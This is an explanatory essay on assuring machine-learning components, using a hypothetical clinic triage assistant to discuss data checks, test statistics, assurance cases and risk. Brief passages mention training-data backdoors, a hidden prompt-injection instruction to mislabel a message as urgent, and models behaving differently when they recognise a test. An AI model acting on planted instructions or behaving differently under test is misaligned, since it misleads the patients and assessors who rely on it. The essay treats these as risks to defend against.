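Training data is in effect a learned model's specification, so both the data and the model need checking. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists four properties of the data to check: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy.

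Relevant data resembles the data the model will receive in use. Messages to a cancer ward, for instance, would be a poor guide to those a general clinic receives. Completeness is about how much of the range of conditions the data covers. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a model has to recognise 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Counting the examples of each combination might show that the data has no 40 mph sign half hidden in light rain in the early morning. Hardly any real data set covers every combination, so the developers have to explain why the gaps are tolerable. Balance is about how many examples there are of each kind. DeepMind trained a model to detect acute kidney failure on data in which 93.6% of patients were male, so its high overall accuracy could hide poor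 results for women.

Accuracy depends largely on the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a model's errors fell by 30% when researchers replaced labels chosen by a majority vote of three eye specialists with labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication. At the clinic, the assessor might ask two nurses to relabel 500 of the supplier's training messages without seeing the original labels. Suppose the nurses mark 30 of the "routine" messages as urgent, and the assessor finds that the supplier inferred its labels from how quickly staff replied. Emergencies that staff overlooked, for example on a Friday evening, would then have trained the model to treat similar messages as routine.

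Some data problems are harder to spot. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that training sets are often so large that another AI system has to label them. The two don't consider such labels high quality. Deleting a sensitive attribute such as race may not remove its influence, because a model can use a proxy such as postcode. Dstl also warns that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing a small amount of training data. A backdoor is a hidden way to alter the model's behaviour in very specific circumstances, which ordinary testing is unlikely to trigger.

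Test data needs the same checks, and the people who build the model must not see all of it. Hawkins and colleagues require three separate sets. Developers train the model on development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. The third set, the verification data, stays hidden from them until they consider a model ready for release. If they saw it earlier, they might fix the model's errors on those particular examples without fixing the wider weakness that caused them.

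### The model

Once the labels are trustworthy, the assessor can compare the model's outputs with them. The kinds of error matter as much as the total, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them. For example, Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that sorts eye patients into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation. On a set of test cases, it classed urgent patients as routine 13 times, while one of the eight specialists who judged the same cases did so 20 times. Developers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of another. Lowering the threshold at which the model classes a case as urgent, for instance, might catch more emergencies but also raise more false alarms.

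An assessor with access to the training process can also inspect the loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training. Dstl says people often overlook it. If the formula penalises every mistake equally, training puts no extra weight on preventing the worst ones, such as reading a stop sign as a 50 mph limit.

The next tests measure robustness, which is how well the model performs on inputs that differ somewhat from its training examples. The assessor could rewrite the clinic's urgent messages with spelling mistakes, in slang or with an apology at the start. Suppose the model misses 3 of 300 original messages but 24 of the 300 versions that open with "sorry to bother you". This finding would be very important because patients who apologise may still need urgent care.

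For some models, mathematical proof can replace part of the testing. Hawkins and colleagues mention a neural network that gives steering advice to unmanned aircraft. Researchers used automated reasoning tools to check that it gives no inconsistent alerts within regions of similar inputs. A proof covers every case within its stated range, including cases nobody would think of testing. But that range may mean little to users. For example, a proof that an image classifier's answer stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06 provides very little information about how the classifier performs in rain.

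Fixing a model is also harder than fixing ordinary software, where a programmer can usually trace a failed test to particular lines of code. Developers may not know what to change in a model, so they gather more examples, retrain it and repeat the tests.

### Surrounding software and hardware

The software around a model can make the model's uncertainty much more dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The sensor systems then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and the software that merged their reports kept switching between these classifications. As a result, the system never correctly predicted her path.

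An assessor can look for problems like this by reading the code that connects the components and testing it with unusual inputs. At the clinic, a very long test message might reveal that the web form passes on only the first 500 characters, so the model never receives the mention of chest pain in the last line. The assessor also needs some confidence in the software toolkits that developers used to build the model, because a fault in a toolkit can end up in the model.

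Hardware can also change a model's answers. Dstl notes that developers often train a model on one kind of machine and run it on another, which may store numbers less precisely to save memory. Speed can matter as much as precision, since a car must decide to turn in time to avoid a tree. Design information about mass-market hardware can be hard to get, so assessors may have to rely on testing. They could run the same 1,000 messages on the supplier's machine and on the clinic's server. If nine labels differ, the supplier's test results don't fully apply to the clinic.

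### What it means for tests to cover the inputs

No test set can include every possible message, so the assessor has to choose which ones to include. Dstl divides inputs into four overlapping domains. The operational domain is part of the input domain, and the failure and adversarial domains are parts of the operational domain.

| Domain | What it contains | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Anything the software can accept, including nonsense | A page of random letters |
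| Operational | Inputs the model should expect in use | Patients' messages |
| Failure | Inputs that may arrive when a related part of the system fails | A message that a faulty web form has cut off halfway |
| Adversarial | Inputs that may arrive during a deliberate attack | A request for a repeat prescription with a hidden instruction to label it urgent |

Tests cover a domain well if they leave no important region untested. According to Dstl, most arguments about coverage are mathematical, or "syntactic". For example, a tester might choose evenly spaced temperatures and show that no large gap remains between them. This is less useful for text, because test messages could be evenly spaced in length from five to five hundred words and all be about prescriptions. The clinic needs "semantic" coverage, based on distinctions that matter in its setting, such as the symptom, the patient's age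 and the style of writing. People have to choose these distinctions, and the tests will miss any that nobody thought of.

Good coverage doesn't produce a good estimate of how often the model will fail. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data to test a model "to breaking point", with a focus on difficult but realistic situations. This helps find faults, but it makes rare situations far more common in the tests than in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) raises the same problem with existing collections of test cases, which often don't follow the pattern of real use. If the clinic's model misses 10% of deliberately confusing messages, the clinic can't conclude that it will miss 400 of the year's 4,000 emergencies. To estimate that number, the assessor needs a separate random sample of real patient messages.

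### The York method, stage by stage

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York organise these checks into a method called AMLAS. It has six stages, which run in parallel with development. In each stage, the team gathers evidence and fits it into a ready-made argument pattern. The completed arguments form an assurance case, a structured argument that the component is safe enough for its role.

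The team first sets the scope by deriving this component's requirements from the safety requirements for the whole system, taking into account people and other safeguards. At the clinic, weekend checks of the routine pile would allow a less strict requirement for the model.

In stage two, the team turns these demands into requirements it can measure on the model. For a car that must identify pedestrians, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the box the model draws around a person should be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains them. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness. The clinic might require the model to label at least 99% of urgent messages correctly, even when they contain spelling mistakes. Experts then consider whether a model that met these requirements would keep patients safe.

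In stage three, data management, the team specifies what the data must contain, assembles the three separate data sets and keeps a log of its decisions. The log is especially important where data were missing, because an assessor should be able to see which values the team estimated and how. Clinical records, for example, may lack 30% to 80% of their values. In stage four, developers build candidate models, compare them on the internal test data and record why they chose one. They watch for overfitting, in which a model does well on its development data but badly on new data.

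Stage five is verification. People sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on the hidden data, and they must run at least one test or proof for every safety requirement. In one example, a network that predicts a car's stopping distance gives safe answers across a grid of weather conditions except at three points, so the testers need more data around those points to find where the unsafe regions begin and end. If verification fails, the team may have to go back and collect more data or even rewrite the requirements.

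In the final stage, the team connects the model to the rest of the system, predicts what errors it will make and shows that the system can tolerate them. It also monitors the assumptions behind the earlier stages. If a pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, the car must measure the light and hand control back to the driver at dusk. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest trials in which the existing process still determines the outcome. The clinic could run its assistant silently for a month while nurses sort every message themselves, and then compare the results.

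*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a component that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system. By its count, the method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, which gives some idea of how much work a single component takes.

AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so a team could follow every stage and still repeat Boeing's mistake with MCAS. It also focuses on offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before anyone uses it. The clinic's assistant relies on a general-purpose language model, and the supplier may never have seen most of that model's training data. The stages on requirements, verification and deployment still apply, but those on data and learning can cover only what the supplier did to adapt the model.

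### What a run of tests without a failure supports

Suppose the assessor tests the model on 300 urgent messages and it labels all of them correctly. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because a model that makes occasional mistakes can label 300 messages correctly by chance.

If the model misses a fraction *p* of urgent messages, the chance that it labels all *n* independent urgent messages correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a miss rate of 1% and 300 messages, the chance is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A perfect score would be unlikely if the true rate were 1% or higher, so an assessor who sees one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. More generally, the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

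| Urgent messages tested, with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Missed urgent messages a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 400 |
| 300 | About 1% | 40 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 4 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 0.4 |

To show that the model misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, the clinic would need to test it on about 30,000 urgent messages without a miss, which is seven and a half years' worth. One miss in *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so one miss in 300 supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 1.6%.

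The rule also applies to subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes this in its account of drug safety, where regulators require the rule for side effects that no trial participant experienced. If 30 of the clinic's 300 test messages came from patients over 80, a perfect score supports only the claim that the error rate for that group is below 10%.

Once failures appear, the assessor may want to estimate their rate. For rare failures, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*/*n*), where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of cases tested. If the model misses about 1% of urgent messages and the clinic wants to know the rate to within half a percentage point, it needs to test roughly 1,500 urgent messages. Finding one failure shows only that failure is possible. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points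 out that testers may need many thousands of runs to see a fault even once if it affects one input in ten thousand.

This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and representative. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is demanding, because testers must draw inputs at random from an accurate picture of real use, reproduce the real environment and judge every answer correctly, and the future must resemble the past. Since only 2% of the clinic's messages are urgent, a random sample would need about 15,000 messages to include 300 urgent ones, and nurses would have to read them all. Using messages from patients who later went to hospital would take much less work, but would leave out any emergency that nobody recognised. Using 300 variations on ten messages would take even less, but would provide little more evidence than the original ten.

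### Why testing can't demonstrate one failure in a billion hours

Makers of passenger aircraft face a much stricter target. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the working life of all aircraft of one type, which comes to about one failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

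The classic papers on the subject reach the same conclusion in different ways. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without failing. This is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so a billion hours without failure would give only even odds of a second billion.

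Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that if testers ran one copy, the first failure would take over a million years on average to appear. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

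Testing may still take too long even if engineers fix each fault as they find it and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six faults. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target only after they had removed 23 faults, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, leaving those that rarely cause trouble. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only once in every 5,000 years of running.

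In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still think the basic message of their earlier work is valid. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment is sound and whether it recognises a wrong answer. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that others have read into their work, because what testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and the degree of confidence people want. For a system that handles one request a month and takes a fraction of a second to test, the testing time falls to 16 days on Butler and Finelli's own figures.

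### What tests of current language models show

Safety tests of language models have the same problem on a smaller scale. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight collections of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still pass all 313 prompts in one collection, StrongREJECT, 73% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, but the largest collection had only 2,100. Seven of the eight were large enough to detect a harm rate of 1%. The collections are therefore useful for finding common failures but not rare ones, and developers could show this without further testing by publishing the upper bound on the harm rate alongside the score.

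Rare failures matter because so many people use these models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) observes that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its testers tried. If the clinic's supplier served 500 similar clinics, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 2,000 missed emergencies a year. A test on 300 urgent messages would still have about a 74% chance of finding no misses.

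Language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gave each model 90 prompts and collected an average of 100 answers per prompt. Models with similar benchmark scores could differ substantially in how often they failed. The ranking also depended on what counted as failure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. A tester who counted only harmful answers would record neither kind of failure.

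Repeating prompts shows how consistent a model is, but 9,000 answers to 90 prompts are not 9,000 independent tests. The clinic would need many different messages and several runs of each. If the model recognises a certain heart attack message in 97 runs out of 100, a single run will probably miss the problem. The supplier's written instructions to the model can also affect its answers, so the assessor should test with the wording the clinic will use, then try a few reworded versions to see how much the answers change.

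The questions and answers in public benchmarks may also end up in a model's training data, so a high score could reflect memory more than skill. Hawkins and colleagues prevent this kind of data leakage by hiding their verification data, but the buyer of a language model usually can't check what it was trained on. The clinic can test the model on private messages that it is unlikely to have seen. It should also make the tests look like ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently, and a perfect score would then show only how it behaves under test. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that typical methods for benchmarking AI systems don't amount to statistically valid testing.

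### How much confidence component work can give

The clinic's system diagram would not show the supplier's mistaken labels, the apologetic patients or the truncated messages. Finding such faults is the strongest reason for doing component-level analysis. Even a modest test is very good at exposing large problems. For example, a model that misses 20% of urgent messages has almost no chance of labelling all of them correctly in a test of 300.

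Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such work is worth doing, but object that for learned models it yields only weak assurance, a term they associate with failure rates of around 1 in 1,000. Conventional software can do much better because engineers both test it and study how it works until they have good reason to believe it contains no serious faults. If this analysis makes them 95% confident of that, *n* hours of testing without a failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours, instead of *n*. An aircraft maker that needs confidence for the first 100,000 hours of service can then get it from 10,000 hours of testing, and use each year's experience to support confidence in the next. The earliest passengers face somewhat more risk, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it remains tolerable throughout.

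Littlewood and Strigini show that a good track record provides little basis for that initial confidence. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that it fails next time. Detailed understanding of the software is a better basis, but engineers largely lack it for learned models.

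Looking inside the model might eventually fill this gap. Researchers have begun to link clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, which could help an assessor see whether the clinic's model responds to symptoms or to something irrelevant, such as politeness. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) judged this to be still some way from the understanding that assurance requires, and they cite later work that found significant differences between people's concepts and those of language models. For now, such inspection is probably more useful for suggesting what to test than for justifying fewer tests.

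Weak assurance may be adequate where failures do limited harm or other safeguards catch them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing could support modest claims for systems that don't pose immediate, frequent dangers to life. At the clinic, a perfect score on 300 representative messages would rule out a miss rate of 20% and make a rate of 1% unlikely. A model that misses 0.5%, or 20 urgent messages a year, would still get a perfect score about 22% of the time.

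## From findings about components to a conclusion about the system

The clinic's board needs to know how many patients with urgent problems will wait too long. That depends on the model, the guard, the nurses and how they work together, so an assessor who has tested every component must still determine what the results imply for the whole service.

### Why good components can make a bad system

Components can each meet their own requirements and still, together, miss cases that the system should catch. Suppose the clinic's supplier adjusts the model to raise fewer false alarms, expecting the guard to catch the obvious emergencies. Whoever writes the guard's phrase list keeps it short, expecting the model to catch the subtle ones. Both decisions are sensible, and both components pass their tests. But the model rates the message "bit of a tight chest, probably nothing" as too mild to flag,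 and the message contains no phrase on the guard's list, so it goes to the routine pile.

Separate reviews can miss this kind of gap too. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, describes a robot that passes two reviews. A security team looks for familiar software vulnerabilities, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither checks whether an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by feeding its sensors misleading input.

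A weak component can also be part of a safe system. A model that misses 5% of urgent messages might be acceptable if a nurse reads every message within the hour.

### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by treating a part, or a simplified picture, as the whole. The finding about the part may still be correct. They think such errors are common in audits of AI companies, partly because it is easy to audit what is most visible instead of what is riskiest. They describe types of error, not particular incidents, but the clinic could encounter all of them.

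One mistake is to treat a finding about the model as a finding about the whole product. Suppose a clinic receives 4,000 urgent messages a year, and the supplier shows that its model labels 99% of urgent messages correctly. That score implies 40 misses a year. But if the clinic's web form cuts messages off after 500 characters, and a tenth of urgent messages mention the danger only after that point, the crucial words will be missing from 400 of the messages the model receives each year.

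An assessor can also test one version of a system while patients use another. Even if the model stays the same, the system's behaviour can change with its instructions, filters, tools, data sources and the rules that route requests between models. Suppose the supplier sends a tenth of messages to a cheaper model at busy times, and that model misses 6% of urgent ones. An assessor who tested the system on a quiet morning would estimate 40 misses a year, but the clinic would have 60 (36 from the main model and 24 from the cheaper one).

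Finally, people can mistake findings about a product for findings about the company behind it. The clinic's supplier might protect its product with secure logins and careful monitoring but keep the model's files on a poorly protected server. Someone who broke into that server could alter the model despite the secure logins. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. Companies also run internal models and special versions for particular customers, and an audit of the best-known product may cover none of them.

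Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as the most important level of analysis. This makes sense for judging how well a company manages its risks. The clinic has a narrower question, and a favourable audit of its supplier wouldn't reveal that nobody opens the routine pile at weekends. The evidence has to cover whatever the conclusion is about, so a larger unit of analysis isn't always better.

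### When the model and the guard miss the same messages

If the model misses 1% of the clinic's 4,000 urgent messages a year, it misses 40. If the guard catches 80% of urgent messages and its failures are independent of the model's, it catches 32 of those 40, and both components miss the other 8. But some patients describe their symptoms in unusual words, which may cause both to miss the message. If the guard catches only half of the messages that the model misses, both miss 20 a year.

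Separate tests of the two components can't distinguish these cases. In both, the model misses 40 urgent messages and the guard misses 800. With those totals, the number of messages that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 40.

The components don't need to share any code or data for this to happen. It is enough that both find the same kind of message difficult, as in this invented breakdown:

| Wording | Urgent messages | Model misses | Guard misses | Both miss |
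|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3,500 | 20 | 350 | 2 |
| Unusual | 500 | 20 | 450 | 18 |
| All | 4,000 | 40 | 800 | 20 |

Within each type of wording, the failures are independent. The guard misses 10% of plainly worded messages, including 10% of the 20 that the model misses, and 90% of unusually worded ones. The total number of messages that both components miss is still 20 instead of 8, because both do worse on the 500 unusually worded messages.

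Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about systems that compare the results of two separately developed components. They have little doubt that the second component improves reliability overall, but say it is very difficult to establish by how much. Such a design therefore probably improves safety more than it improves confidence in the system's safety.

The assessor can measure how much the components' failures overlap by running both on the same messages, but only the messages that the model misses are informative. A sample of 300 urgent messages would contain about three of these. The guard would catch all three 51% of the time if the failures were independent, and 12.5% of the time if it caught only half of what the model misses, so even catching all three would be weak evidence of independence.

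### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case, the kind of structured argument that AMLAS produces for a component, can also cover a whole system. It shows how the assessor reached the conclusion from test results and design findings. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) reports that safety engineers introduced the idea in the 1970s and began to organise the argument around explicit claims in the 1990s.

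A claim is a statement that people can judge true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from a firm that developed one of the standard notations, gives the example "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually through several smaller claims.

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of this method. It originally allowed only five kinds of argument step, and they have since added a sixth for arguments that refute the opposite claim.

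| Step | What it does | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Safe enough" becomes a yearly limit on missed messages |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another | A claim about the deployed model becomes one about the tested model |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts, such as components, hazards or periods | The service is safe at launch and stays safe later |
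| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Two miss rates give a number of missed messages |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what it measured | A test report shows that the model missed 40 messages |

A step may also need a side-claim, which states a condition for the step to work. For example, if an argument deals with hazards one by one, the side-claim is that the list includes every hazard, alone and in combination. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires each step to guarantee that the larger claim is true if the smaller claims and the side-claim are true. It rejects steps in which the smaller claims only "strongly suggest" the larger one, because the gap could hide a safety flaw.

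They also separate what evidence measures from what it means. During the Second World War, American analysts had data on aircraft that returned from combat, which showed 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that it would be a mistake to armour the fuselage on this evidence. Aircraft with heavy engine damage had not come back to be counted, so the engines needed the armour. The clinic could make the same mistake with a log of urgent messages that nurses find in the routine pile, since the log would omit any they overlook.

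### A short case for the clinic's assistant

Suppose the supplier tested the model on 4,000 urgent messages from several clinics, and it missed 40. The clinic tested its guard on 500 other urgent messages, and it missed 100. After the design review, the clinic changed the guard to read patients' original words instead of the model's summary. The board will tolerate at most 15 urgent messages a year getting past both components. The case for launching might go as follows.

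1. *Top claim:* The assistant is safe enough to sort messages in English from the clinic's adult patients.
2. *Concretion:* "Safe enough" means that at most 15 urgent messages a year get past both the model and the guard.
3. *Decomposition:* The assistant meets this limit at launch and will continue to meet it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses the same split.
4. *Calculation, for the launch:* 4,000 × 1% × 20% = 8, which is below 15. The side-claim is that the guard's failures are independent of the model's.
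5. *Substitution:* The miss rates from the tests apply at this clinic. The side-claim is that the clinic will use the tested versions and that its patients write similar messages.
6. *Evidence incorporation:* The two test reports support the miss rates. The design review supports the side-claim in step 4, because a poor summary by the model can no longer mislead the guard.

Step 4 uses the design finding as a reason to multiply the two rates from the tests.

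### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't adequately support a claim, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. In Assurance 2.0, anyone with a doubt attaches it to the relevant part of the argument, and the case no longer counts as sound until someone deals with it. If the doubt proves mistaken, it stays on record for later readers who have the same doubt. If it proves correct, the developers must change the argument or the system, unless the problem is minor enough to accept openly as a remaining risk.

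Suppose a reviewer raises three doubts about the clinic's case. The first is that the miss rates are only estimates from samples. If both rates are at the high end of their margins of error, the model misses 1.3% of urgent messages and the guard 23.5%, so about 12 a year get past both. This is below 15, so the case still holds.

The reviewer then notices that the clinic plans to install a newer model than the one the supplier tested. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example, where engineers use the previous version of a system to check a tool that judges test results. If the requirements have since changed, that check provides no evidence about how the tool handles the changes. The clinic should install the tested model or ask the supplier to repeat the test on the newer one.

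The last doubt is that unusual wording may defeat both components. The design review removed one cause of shared failures but didn't rule out others. The clinic asks the supplier for the 40 messages that the model missed and runs the guard on them. The guard catches only 20, a miss rate of 50%. The calculation becomes 4,000 × 1% × 50% = 20, which is above the limit, so the case fails.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measures of how much a piece of evidence should count. One, from wartime codebreaking, is log(*P*(*E*|*C*)/*P*(*E*|not *C*)), which compares how likely the evidence *E* is if the claim *C* is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. The guard's 80% score in its own test is equally likely whether or not its failures are independent of the model's, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the score is not evidence either way about independence. However, catching exactly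 20 of the 40 missed messages is about 7,500 times more likely if the guard catches half of such messages than if it catches 80%.

The clinic could now add phrases from the missed messages to the guard's list, but it would need new messages to test the result. If both components missed the same message zero times in about 800 urgent messages, roughly ten weeks' worth, the rule of three would support the limit of 15 shared misses a year. This tests the two components together, so the clinic does not have to assume that they fail independently.

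Gohar and Hunter say in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) that the search for defeaters often lacks structure, and they sort real examples into seven broad categories. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording what each doubt affects, how serious it is, who reviewed it and what risk remains. Some engineers count how many known doubts they have resolved, but *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. The clinic, for example, could have resolved two of its three doubts and still had a case that failed.

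### How confidence in the parts adds up

Some assessors also put a number on their confidence in the top claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of an argument that an AI system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They expect such high confidence to be very difficult to reach where the components involve judgements about the future.

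Multiplying in this way can understate an argument's strength when two pieces of evidence support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend it for general use. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. But methods may share weaknesses, just as components can. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the methods are different enough, multiplying 99.5% by 90% reduces the result to just under 90%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone.

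These percentages describe how strongly an assessor believes a claim, not how often a component fails. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 earlier methods for calculating this confidence, all of which could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby say in their 2024 paper that the absolute values mean little and that the calculations are mainly useful for comparing arguments. An assessor could use them to find the weakest part of the clinic's case, but shouldn't tell the board that the assistant is "95% safe".

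### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case can become false when the system it describes changes. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They also suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of models to check whether the deployed model is the one they audited. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk. They count retraining a model as a change that people must manage.

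The clinic could record the versions of the model, its instructions, the guard's phrase list and the web form, and run the same 200 messages through the system every morning. If several labels changed overnight, the clinic would know that something was different, but a small change might alter none of the labels and go unnoticed.

The structure of the case also helps the clinic decide what to retest. A new phrase list affects the guard's test result and the overlap between the two components, but not the model's own miss rate. A new web form could affect everything, because every message passes through it.

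### Acceptance as a condition of assurance

Kapusta and colleagues build their framework around the top claim that the system will do its job throughout its life without creating "unacceptable risks", provided people use it within its stated limits. Developers first prepare by documenting the system, dividing the top claim into smaller ones and planning how to support them. They then repeatedly assess and improve the system while building the assurance case. They maintain the case once the system is in use.

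A system counts as "assured" only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. Good test reports aren't enough, and neither is a finished case that nobody has approved. If the clinic adopted this rule, its assistant would remain unassured until the board, and perhaps the nurses, had accepted the case.

The rule makes clear that somebody must take responsibility for the conclusion about the whole system. But people can accept a bad argument, and the framework gives developers considerable influence over the outcome. Developers set the procedure by which stakeholders express their confidence, and they keep working through the second phase until they obtain acceptance. The framework also doesn't require any particular level of performance or risk. Acceptance is therefore poor evidence that the claim is true, although it is a sensible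 condition for using a system.

### Objections to assurance cases

People trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this objection and regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. Outside reviewers can help, but they mostly arrive towards the end, so Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for defeaters from the start. They also suggest that a separate team write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. This helps less if the developers choose which doubts to record, since they may prefer those they can answer. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend involving outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. At the clinic, a receptionist who reads patients' messages every day might think of the problem with unusual wording long before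 the supplier does.

Critics can also object that assurance cases are written to persuade, usually by developers who want approval. Assurance 2.0 makes it harder to mislead by requiring precise claims. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if failures along the way don't count, so the claim should say that the system passed that many tests in a row and that testers saw no other failures. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, assessors don't repeat the developers' work, but they can commission their own analyses and write their own statement of what the case supports. This is a good safeguard only if assessors have enough time and access.

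A neat diagram can make a weak argument look complete. Bloomfield and Rushby's software checks that the parts of a case connect properly and that every branch ends in evidence, an assumption or an accepted doubt. But it doesn't interpret the claims, so a case full of false statements could pass these checks. They argue that strict steps and side-claims make gaps easier to see. An unfinished step can even include the side-claim "something missing here". In the clinic's case, independence is a separate claim that a reviewer can challenge, rather than an assumption hidden in the calculation 4,000 × 1% × 20%.

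This answer is convincing for conditions somebody has thought of. It is weaker for a side-claim such as "we have identified all the hazards", which usually rests on evidence that competent people carefully followed a respected method. That evidence is useful, but they may still have missed a hazard, and the diagram would look just as complete.

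## Estimating the likelihood and impact of malfunction and misuse

The clinic's assurance case failed because about 20 urgent messages a year would get past both the model and the guard. The board can't yet tell from that number how much harm to expect, because some of the 20 patients will give up waiting and call an ambulance, while others may sit at home with a heart attack until Monday. The assessor still has to estimate how often a missed message hurts someone and how badly, and then make the same estimates for deliberate misuse.

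### Likelihood, severity and exposure

Risk usually means the likelihood of a bad event combined with its severity, but definitions differ on what that event is. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" and the severity of that harm. Dstl defines it as the likelihood of *failure* combined with the consequences of that failure.

Dstl's wording suits engineers who count failures per flying hour. But a failure doesn't always cause harm. For example, a nurse may read a wrongly sorted message within ten minutes. Harm can also occur without a failure, such as when a patient writes "chest pain" to get a repeat prescription sooner. The AI Act's wording covers such misuse more naturally, so risk here means the likelihood of harm combined with its severity.

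Dstl adds a third quantity, exposure, which grows with the number of systems in use and how long people use them. Suppose 8 urgent messages a year get past both components at each clinic, and one in ten causes serious harm.

| Use of the assistant | Missed urgent messages | Expected cases of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| One clinic for a month | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| One clinic for a year | 8 | 0.8 |
| 500 clinics for a year | 4,000 | 400 |
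| 500 clinics for five years | 20,000 | 2,000 |

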